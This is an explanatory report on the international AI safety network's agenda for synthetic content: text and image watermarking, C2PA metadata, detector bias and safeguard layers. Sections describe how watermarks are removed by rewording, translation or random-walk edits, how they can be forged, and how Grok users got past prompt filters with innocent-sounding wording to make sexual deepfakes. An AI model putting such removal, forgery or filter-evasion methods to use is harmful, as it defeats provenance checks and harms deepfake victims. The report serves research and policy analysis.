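The agenda also covers detection that uses more than the content itself. An investigator could look at which accounts shared a video, what else their owners had posted, and whether similar material had appeared elsewhere. This evidence could help expose campaigns by organised groups that mix real and synthetic material, which judging each file separately would not reveal.

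The members also point out that few researchers had studied how people work with detection tools when the stakes are high. WITNESS runs a task force in which journalists and fact-checkers help identify deepfakes. The members want to know how such experts interpret a tool's output and what they do next.

The final topic, improving existing transparency techniques and inventing new ones, is by far the broadest. It was open-ended because many of the problems come from weaknesses in the underlying algorithms, including those for watermarking and perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints.

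### Who supports the agenda?

The agenda's nine supporters are Australia, Canada, France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. They agreed to use it as a reference when they plan their work and set priorities. The agenda is "not binding on Network members", who each decide what to work on, so its supporters have not promised to study any of its topics or fund research on them.

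The United States was still leading the Network when the members met in Vancouver. The UK was not due to take over until after November, the head of the South Korean institute said in Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). No government appears to have given an official reason why the United States is not among the agenda's supporters.

American policy changed considerably after the San Francisco meeting. In February 2025, the new US administration refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit (Fortune, 2025). On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department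 told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and did not mention synthetic content among its tasks. In its July AI plan, the administration instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

It is unclear whether the US government objected to the parts of the agenda about trust and information. The UK also declined to sign the Paris declaration, and days later it announced that its institute would stop working on the spread of disinformation through AI, yet it supports the agenda. In the same month, the United States was the only member to stay out of the Network's joint test of AI agents, which covered cybersecurity, one of CAISI's own priorities. Its absence from the agenda may therefore have had little to do with synthetic content.

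### The principles promised for Paris

The Network does not appear to have published the shared principles on synthetic content that its members hoped to present at the Paris summit. The work was at an early stage when they announced it. According to MLex's summary of the official statement, *International AI safety network agrees ‘aspects’ for advanced risk assessment, collaboration* (2024), the members agreed on the qualities of a good risk assessment but only discussed synthetic content. The European Commission says the members hoped good practice would bring the various parties closer together while technical methods were still developing.

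The Network took part in the summit, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it under the "Trust in AI" track. The members may have finished the principles and kept them private, or they may have moved some of their ideas into the research agenda. Security, reliability, privacy and accessibility were among the aims of the principles, and they are also the four qualities that the agenda says members want in any transparency technique. But this list of qualities to study is much less useful to developers than advice on how to achieve them would be.

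### Synthetic content in the Network's later work

After July 2025, synthetic content almost disappeared from the Network's public work. In Vancouver, the members agreed to keep collaborating despite their governments' different approaches, and some blocked a proposal to rename the group. When the UK government announced the Network's new name and focus in December, it did not mention synthetic content.

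In February 2026, UK AISI published eight points that the members agreed on and five open questions. None of them is about synthetic content. The closest point is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The United States did endorse this work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

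*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that software can grade, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, including automated checks of whether a model refuses a harmful request, though the network's members may return to these later. The guide is therefore of little help with the agenda's questions about safeguards. According to UK AISI, the members planned to focus particularly on AI agents next.

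Australia and Canada have continued to pursue the subject together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* on 5 March 2026. Ayres and Charlton report in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that an Australian minister had signed it at the AI summit in India. Under the memorandum, the two countries may conduct joint studies to establish best practices on synthetic content, and joint research on safeguards and other ways to reduce AI risks, building on their earlier work on deepfakes. The plan to establish best practices suggests that, more than a year after the Paris summit, the two countries leading this work did not think the Network had settled the matter.

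Unlike the agenda, the memorandum has a deadline. The two governments were to write a work plan within 180 days of the memorandum taking effect, or by about the start of September 2026, but they did not commit to publishing the plan. The memorandum is also not legally binding and provides no money, and each country pays its own costs.

### How useful is the agenda to funders?

The agenda is more useful for finding gaps in research than for choosing between them. The members describe their list as neither exhaustive nor ranked by importance, and they set no budget, deadline or way to measure progress. A foundation with $250,000 to spend could fund a watermark that survives translation or a study of how Kenyan voters react to labels on AI-generated videos. Both fit the agenda, but the agenda wouldn't help the foundation decide which matters more. Almost any sensible proposal on synthetic content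 would fit, so a funder could hardly use the agenda to turn one down.

It would also be hard to tell whether the research had succeeded, because the members gave no targets. They didn't say, for example, whether it would be enough for a new watermark to survive translation into French in 80% of cases. Some topics also overlap. Benchmarks for detectors appear under both tests of existing techniques and new approaches, so two funders could pay for much the same work.

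The agenda gives funders some useful direction. It identifies three gaps: independent researchers do too little of the work on safeguards against NCII, most research on detecting synthetic text covers English and a few other well-resourced languages, and there is little evidence from outside the Global North. Companies have less reason to fund work on these gaps, so public and charitable money could make more difference there.

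In the Network's defence, a voluntary group can only signal its priorities, because each government controls its own spending. The members also found little consensus on which research to put first. To rank it, nine governments would have had to settle a question that was still open among researchers. A bad ranking could also have diverted money from good projects.

This explains why the agenda has no budget and no obligations, but a voluntary group can still set itself deadlines. In February 2026, UK AISI promised that the UK, as coordinator, would lead members in writing more detailed evaluation guidance that year, and the first guide was ready in July. Members could have promised to review progress on synthetic content after two years. Each supporter could also have named the topics it meant to work on, without committing money, so funders would have known which topics nobody had taken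 up.

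## How reliably can AI-generated content be marked and detected?

Companies can mark AI-generated content well enough to recognise a long, unaltered text or a file that has kept its metadata. The marks often disappear when people edit, translate or convert the content, and a determined person can probably remove any watermark. Content-based detectors work without marks but can wrongly flag human work as AI-generated. In a 2023 test, they flagged most of the essays by non-native English writers. Eight of the 15 topics in the Network's research agenda are about these techniques. By December 2026, researchers had made progress on several of them but had fully resolved none.

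### How the techniques fit together

In its November 2024 guidance report, NIST sorted the technical methods into two groups. Provenance data tracking means recording where content came from, in a watermark or metadata. Synthetic content detection means examining content for such a record or for other signs that AI made it. The groups overlap, since an invisible watermark is useless without software that can find it. Some watermarks show only that a particular system made the content, while others carry details such as the owner, the time or an ID number.

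NIST suggested using the techniques together. A robust watermark is likely to stay in an image as it moves between platforms, while signed metadata provides more information if it survives. According to NIST, none of the techniques is a complete solution. Even with perfect records, for example, a genuine photo of a riot can deceive people if someone presents it as a picture of a different city.

NIST thought most of the approaches might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. Since then, text watermarking has moved from research papers into commercial chatbots, mainly because of EU law.

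### A text watermark, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one partly at random. A watermark makes use of that random choice. The simplest method to follow is an early one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues from 2023, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, describe in three steps:

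1. The software turns the preceding tokens into a number, using a fixed formula called a hash.
2. It uses this number to split the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The same preceding tokens always produce the same split.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.

To check a text, a detector repeats the first two steps for every token and counts the green ones. Human writers don't know the lists, so they use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector then calculates

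z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text would have γT green tokens on average. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance between that average and the count in an unmarked text. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the average.

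In a 200-word text where each word counts as one token and half of the vocabulary is on the green list (γ = 0.5), chance would produce 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the text has 140 green words, z = 40/7.07 = 5.7. Roughly one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high. If somebody then translates the text into 200 words of French, choosing words without regard to the lists, the green count drops back to about half, say 104. Then z = 4/7.07 = 0.6, and about three in ten unmarked texts would score at least that high.

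z depends strongly on the length of the text. If 70% of the words are green, as in the first case, z is 2.8 for a text of 50 words but 11.3 for one of 800, because the surplus of green words grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

Green lists change how often a model uses certain words, which could make its writing worse. Some later methods avoid this, including SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Claude's watermark is a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the choice between suitable words such as "overcast" and "grey" depends on a secret key and the few preceding words instead of the usual random number. Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on part of the live traffic of its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked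 and unwatermarked answers.

A text watermark can't work where only one word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays or stories.

### How well do the watermarks in chatbots work?

OpenAI set its text watermark detector to wrongly flag no more than about 1% of unmarked texts. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector then caught about 80% of marked 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

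The green-list example helps explain why the rate falls so steeply. Suppose the list for each word depends on all four words before it, and someone replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word still helps the detector only if it and the four before it are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The surplus of 40 green words shrinks to nine or ten, and z falls from 5.7 to about 1.3. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags only texts with a z above about 2.3, so it would miss most such texts. OpenAI's method may differ, but any watermark that depends on neighbouring words has this problem to some degree.

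The weak result probably isn't due to an unusually poor design. OpenAI says its watermark, textGrain, "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID for text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which quotes The Verge. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI had already released public tools to identify images and audio from its models, but it is offering text detection to researchers first.

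If a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a marked chatbot, a detector with 80% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 80 of the chatbot's essays and nine that students wrote themselves. If the students who cheated changed a quarter of the chatbot's words, the detector would flag only 17 of their essays and still flag nine by other students, so about a third of the accused would be innocent. Real essays are often longer than 200 tokens, which would make detection more reliable, but the teacher would still need other evidence before acting on a positive result.

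Each company can also recognise only its own mark. The teacher could not use Claude's key to tell whether another company's model wrote a text, and so would have to try every company's detector. If ten independent detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 10% of human essays would trigger at least one of them. A shared service could set a lower false-alarm rate for each test, but it would then miss more marked texts.

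A correct detection can be misleading too, because the mark shows only that the model chose many of the words. If someone writes a speech in Korean and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas are the speaker's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who have Claude tidy up or translate a press release. Anthropic thinks text that Claude only lightly proofreads would often contain too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected.

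Coverage also has gaps. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain settings that control word selection. Unmarked text could therefore still come from a supported model.

### Can a watermark survive translation?

The agenda's question about translation comes from the study by He and colleagues. They used two small open models and three watermarking methods to answer 500 English prompts, then had GPT-3.5 translate the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Depending on the model and method, watermark strength after translation differed from the original by an average of 84% to 98%. The watermarks survived no better in French and German, even though those languages are much closer to English than Chinese and Japanese are.

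In another test, the model answered in Chinese and a translator put the answer into English. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Two of the methods scored 0.61 and 0.54, and the third, which takes account of the meaning of the preceding words, scored 0.67.

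He and colleagues based a remedy, X-SIR, on the third method. It uses a dictionary to group words that mean the same in different languages and puts each group on one list, so if "house" is green, "maison" is too. The split between the lists also depends on the meaning of the preceding words, so a sentence and its translation should lead to similar splits. In tests with Chinese and Japanese, X-SIR raised the AUROC by 0.22 on average and increased the share of marked texts detected by 45 percentage points.

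The researchers write that X-SIR "does not solve the issue". It did not reduce the loss of strength in French and German, which the model's vocabulary covered less well. The dictionary also contains only whole words, while many models split words into pieces.

Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) later ran a broader test in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, assessing four watermarking methods in four languages against users who can work in more than one language. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) introduces LUNA, which varies the strength of the mark within a sentence to suit each language's grammar. This could make watermarks fit more languages, but LUNA is designed mainly to place the mark well when a model writes, not to preserve it through later translation.

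In late 2026, Anthropic still listed translation among the ways Claude's text can lose its watermark. The laboratory results suggest that a watermark tied to meaning could survive translation between languages for which the method has good dictionaries. It is not yet known whether this would also work with a modern commercial model, across dozens of languages and with few false alarms.

### Can any watermark stop a determined attacker?

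Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark has to survive only certain changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. A strong watermark must survive any change an attacker with realistic computing power could make without making the content noticeably worse. They proved that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the attacker knows neither the secret key nor the watermarking method.

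One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is as good as the original. The other is that small random changes preserve quality often enough, and that a long series of them can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The proof depends on the need to avoid false alarms. Let ε be the chance that the detector flags content produced without the key. A useful detector needs a small ε, so most possible good answers to a prompt must count as unmarked. After an attacker makes enough changes that preserve quality, the result no longer depends much on the original answer or its key. The detector therefore flags it with a probability of about ε, as it would any other unmarked answer. If ε is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 99% of the time. A designer could make the attack harder by marking a larger share of the good answers, but the detector would then flag more innocent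 people's work.

The attacker does not need to preserve the meaning. Someone who wants a passing essay, for example, will accept a different essay that gets the same grade. The theorem is therefore more relevant to tasks with many acceptable results than to tasks where the exact content matters.

It is plausible to assume that an attacker can judge the quality of an answer, since judging one is usually no harder than writing one, and better models make it easier. The assumption about small changes fails when a question has only one right answer, but such answers can't be watermarked either. Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on three text watermarks. The average z-score for the green-list method fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the originals only slightly better. The attack also removed image watermarks.

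Zhang and colleagues point out that watermarks can still be useful despite their theorem about determined attackers. A weak watermark can make cheating and mass-produced misinformation harder, help developers keep AI-generated text out of their training data, and help trace exact copies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also cites researchers who think marks can be reliable against less sophisticated adversaries and reduce harm at scale.

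This reply is convincing for content that people pass on unchanged, such as a picture forwarded in a family chat or a thousand identical spam reviews, but less so for text that people normally revise. OpenAI's figures suggest that editing could remove most of the protection even when the editor isn't trying to hide anything.

The benefit of watermarking also depends on how many developers adopt it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, note that an attacker could use a model without a watermark, so all major models would need one. In their tests, repeated rewording by another AI model cut detection of green-list watermarks from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Human raters gave 70% of the reworded texts high marks for preserving the content.

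Watermarks can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn enough about a watermark from a model's answers to write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. The attacker could then make a company appear responsible for offensive text. A watermark that survives more editing does not necessarily resist forgery better, so a benchmark has to test for both.

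### Signed metadata and where it gets lost

The C2PA standard uses signed records instead of statistics. A compatible camera or program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file's content does. It puts the hash in a record with other information, such as which tool made the file and whether AI was involved. It then signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. Other software can recalculate the hash and check the signature to detect any change to the content or the record. A compatible editing program adds its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so a file can carry a history of its edits.

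Claude attaches such a record to supported files, including PNG and JPEG images, and Anthropic offers a free tool to check it. A valid record is much stronger evidence than a watermark score because nobody can produce the signature without access to the signing key or a device that holds it. But somebody can still deceive people by using a signing camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen, since the resulting record can correctly show that the camera took the photo.

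The main weakness is that the record, like other metadata, is easy to lose. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. A screenshot is a new file that shows the same picture without its history. Because records are routinely lost for innocent reasons, a viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

Software can recover a lost record through a soft binding, which uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance to find a copy stored elsewhere. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says in its agenda that developers still have trouble fitting soft bindings into the existing system of certificates and preserving edits by different people. A soft binding also can't be more reliable than the watermark or fingerprint it uses.

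Marks are also missing because services differ in what they support. Text from supported Claude models carries the watermark when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Claude adds C2PA records only on platforms that offer its file-generation features. Someone who knows that Claude marks its files could easily conclude, wrongly, that an unmarked file didn't come from Claude. How often platforms show surviving records to users, and whether people understand them, has more to do with labels than with the C2PA standard itself.

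### How accurate can a content-based detector be?

A content-based detector depends on differences between human and AI content. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on any such detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the probability distributions of human and AI texts differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At any threshold, the share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. The bound follows from averaging the best possible detection rate over all false-alarm rates.

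If TV = 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than guessing. At this TV, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch at most 21% of AI texts. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

How worrying this is depends on how close AI writing has come to human writing, which the theorem does not establish. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the distance between them shrank as models in the GPT-2 family got larger, but to calculate it they had to replace the vocabulary with five broad categories. Later models may write more like people in some ways and still have recognisable habits. A watermark avoids the limit by deliberately making AI text different, which can bring TV close to 1.

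Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) gave a more hopeful reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. If human and AI texts differ at all, a detector can become reliable given enough samples. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after a single toss, but after 200 tosses the difference is usually clear. This helps a platform that can examine hundreds of posts from one account, but is much less useful for a single short essay or an account whose owner mixes AI posts with genuine ones.

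False alarms can also fall mainly on one group. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

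The likely cause was simple vocabulary. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 56.7%.

These numbers come from small samples and from 2023 detectors, most of which relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Newer detectors may do better. The study is still a good reason to report false alarms separately for different groups, because an average over all students could look acceptable even if nearly all the mistakes fell on a few of them.

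Watermarks have an advantage here because their key is random, which lets designers limit false alarms without knowing anything about how people write, as Zhang and colleagues explain. A student with a small English vocabulary would be no more likely than anyone else to produce the pattern by accident. But if students wrote a draft in their own language and had a chatbot translate it, the translation would contain a real watermark. A school that treated every watermark as proof of cheating would then be unfair to these students.

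CSIRO's study showed that deepfake detectors also have difficulty with material unlike their training examples. The bound on AUROC applies to pictures and sound too, since the proof works for any two probability distributions. These media have more room for marks than a short text does, because an image has millions of pixels and people don't notice tiny changes to them. This may be one reason OpenAI opened its image and audio tools to the public before its text detector.

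### Can outsiders check the companies' claims?

Outsiders have a hard time testing a text watermark without the company's help. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key, using a published test that asks a model to repeat a short string of digits and then choose one of four words. If the model is watermarked, its favoured word should shift with the digits in the same way across many prompts. The test detected a watermark that Desyatirikov had added to a small open model, but found none in ten different set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries one.

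This does not show that the watermark was missing. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding words have come up before. If the software also counts words in the user's prompt, the test checks the very words that are left unmarked. Desyatirikov confirmed on the open model that the test would then miss the watermark, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way.

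In a redesigned test, the probability of the favoured word varied by 0.57 across contexts on Fable, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. The probability also varied by 0.59 on an unmarked open model, so an effect this large does not prove there is a watermark. After Anthropic marked the two Claude models, one began to show a similar pattern without any refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation for Fable's result too.

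Independent evaluators need access to the companies' detectors. By December 2026, Anthropic was offering its detector in a private preview to regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and other eligible groups. Researchers with access could edit and translate Claude's texts and measure how often the mark survives. Without access, they can study published methods on their own models, but these may differ from the commercial versions in ways that change the result.

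### Where the agenda's eight topics stand

Watermarks and metadata handle edits differently, which bears on the agenda's question of how a watermark should change when someone edits the content. C2PA metadata can list each edit to a file, while editing a text weakens its watermark. Claude's watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Linking watermarks to metadata could help with images, but people share most text by copying and pasting it, without a file to hold the list of edits.

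Developers could also keep copies of what their models produce and compare suspicious texts with them. But Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated rewording cut one such system's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. Storing people's conversations with a chatbot would also threaten their privacy.

| Topic | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How authentication standards interact | Open | Cameras, photo editors and chatbots can all use C2PA, but files still lose their records between services |
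| Benchmarks for removing, altering and forging watermarks | Partly answered | Researchers have measured the effects of rewording and translation and shown that forgery is possible, but how watermarks should reflect edits is unsettled |
| Evaluation of transparency techniques | Partly answered | OpenAI has given detection rates for text, but outsiders need the companies' detectors to check such claims |
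| Text watermarks that survive translation | Partly answered | X-SIR helps with some languages in the laboratory, but translation can still remove Claude's mark |
| Better content-based detectors | Partly answered | Researchers know a likely cause of false alarms for non-native writers, but detectors still struggle with unfamiliar fakes |
| Detection that uses evidence beyond the content | Open | More samples should help in theory, but real accounts can mix human and AI material |
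| How people work with detection tools | Open | CSIRO has a tool that explains its verdicts, but experts may still misread or over-trust such explanations |
| New and improved techniques | Partly answered | Text watermarks can now leave quality almost unchanged, but they remain easy to weaken |

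## How well do model safeguards work, and how do fakes and labels affect trust?

Safeguards can fail on a very large scale, even when a company has several in place. In the winter of 2025–26, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, perhaps three million in 11 days. Labels on AI-generated content have modest effects. They make people believe fakes a little less, but they also make people more doubtful of true posts with AI pictures and make unlabelled posts seem slightly more genuine. The remaining seven of the 15 topics in the Network's research agenda cover safeguards and social effects.

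### What each layer of safeguards can stop

Developers can apply safeguards at four points: before they train a model, inside the trained model, when a request arrives, and after the model produces its output.

Developers can filter the data before training. They can compare it with hash lists, which hold digital fingerprints of child abuse images already known to investigators. They can also use classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to look for images that are not on any list. A model trained without such images is less likely to reproduce them. But classifiers make mistakes, and a model can combine things it learned separately, so clean data does not guarantee harmless output. Filtering does less against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The offender usually supplies the victim's photo with the request, so removing that photo from the training data would not have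 helped.

In concept erasing, developers retrain a model after its main training so that it doesn't make sexual images. Every copy of the model then includes the safeguard, even copies that people run on their own computers, where the company's filters don't apply. But "sexual image" has no sharp boundary, so developers may erase too little and leave some harmful images possible, or erase so much that the model may fail to depict swimmers or classical statues. Further training can also weaken this and other safeguards.

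A prompt check screens the request before the model starts work. It takes little computing power and can block obviously harmful requests, but people can get around it by describing a harmful picture in harmless words. An output check screens the finished picture before the user sees it, so the wording matters less. However, it has to estimate whether a person in the picture is under 18, which is hard even for people. Hash lists are of little use at this stage because a newly generated image is not on any list.

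Consent complicates safeguards at every layer. A company can refuse all sexual images of children, but a sexual image of an adult is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only if the person did not agree to it, and neither the prompt nor the picture shows whether they did. The company therefore has to verify consent or refuse to make sexual images of any real person.

Several layers of safeguards should stop more harmful content than one. If a prompt check misses 5% of harmful requests and an output check misses 5% of the resulting images, only 0.25% of harmful requests get through, or 2,500 in a million, provided the two checks' errors are unrelated. But if the requests that get past the first check also tend to get past the second, the combined figure could be close to 5%, or 50,000 in a million.

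### How Grok's safeguards failed

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into the social media platform X. The most detailed public account of its failure is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which presents findings under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

According to the companies, Grok already had prompt and output filters, content moderation and hash lists before the scandal. Some classifiers looked for keywords such as "child". In July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December it added a button that let people on X edit other users' pictures. Within days, users were getting round the filters with innocent-sounding words.

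Nobody has an exact count of the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million. The commissioner endorsed neither figure but concluded that such images were present, and the companies did not deny it. X removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way of counting the images from Grok's separate app and website.

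The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. They took more than ten days to introduce their main technical fixes, which the commissioner considered too slow. On 8 January, xAI blocked sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people on the Grok account that replies publicly on X, and limited that account's image tool to paying users. It extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

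These measures probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. X reported that Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting total. The non-profit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the more than 20,000 images it examined from the week around New Year. By mid-January the share in its sample was close to 10%. Someone in minimal clothing is not necessarily a victim, and some of the drop may have come from the limit on free users rather than from better filters.

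The commissioner also criticised how the companies had assessed the risks. In its privacy assessment, xAI recognised that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but it rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low" because of its safeguards. It did not consider that large numbers of people might make them, or separately assess the Grok account on X, which posts pictures straight into public conversations. The companies argued that users were mainly responsible for what they made. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

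Canada's privacy commissioner asked the companies behind Grok to suspend its image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits, which are to include statistics on effectiveness. According to Reuters' *Musk's Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes* (2026), the commissioner cannot order changes or impose fines. The case was still unresolved when the findings were published on 11 June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website that week.

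Other authorities have been slower to reach conclusions. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Very large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. X classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" in one of them. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry after the reports about Grok, but its warning to X in October was about hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog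 warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The case is strong evidence that several layers of safeguards are not enough. It is weaker evidence about which layer failed, because the companies have not published how many requests each layer stopped. It is also weak evidence about the technology's limits, since xAI added stronger measures within weeks. The commissioner thought strong safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harm at a comparable cost.

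Better safeguards at one company also do not stop services built to make such images. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in September 2026 that a company had let a network of identifiable bad actors run thousands of ads for non-consensual deepfake nudes.

### Why is it hard for independent researchers to test safeguards?

The law is the main obstacle to testing safeguards against CSAM. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, often with no exception for research. Researchers who tested whether a model could make such images would commit a crime if it did. They can study related questions, such as how often a filter misses adult nudity or misjudges someone's age, but a filter that does well on each test separately could still miss sexual images of children.

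Research on NCII is easier in principle because adults can consent to the use of their photos. But a test with consenting volunteers still produces sexual images of real people, and researchers have to protect those images because a leak would cause the harm they are studying.

The other obstacle is access, because someone who tests a commercial chatbot from outside sees only whether it produced a picture. A refusal could come from the prompt check, the model or the output check, and the company may change any of them during the study. To measure each layer, researchers need the company's logs or a version of the model with some layers switched off. Even the Canadian commissioner, who has legal powers to investigate, received no figures showing how well the safeguards worked in Grok's app and on its website. The annual audits could help if the companies publish the results.

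### How often do platforms label AI-generated content?

Watermarks and metadata help ordinary users only if platforms read them and display a label. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, run in September with 17 files from ten AI tools.

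| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram may have improved that much, but the two teams used different AI tools, and in the September test a single file changes a platform's rate by 6 to 13 percentage points. Results also vary by tool. In March, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September, it did not label the one OpenAI video in the test.

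Of the 17 files, 15 carried a machine-readable mark, so the AI tools did not cause most of the misses. Platforms also removed most marks when they processed the files, although Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still recognise some of the content. A labelled video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may therefore carry no mark. The Washington Post found much the same in an earlier test quoted by the AI Incident Database. No platform kept the signed record on the Post's test video, and only YouTube showed a notice, in a description that users had to open.

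These tests are easier than real life, because people who want to deceive others can remove the marks first. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 of them by hand. Searches for words linked to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", produced 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only images with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

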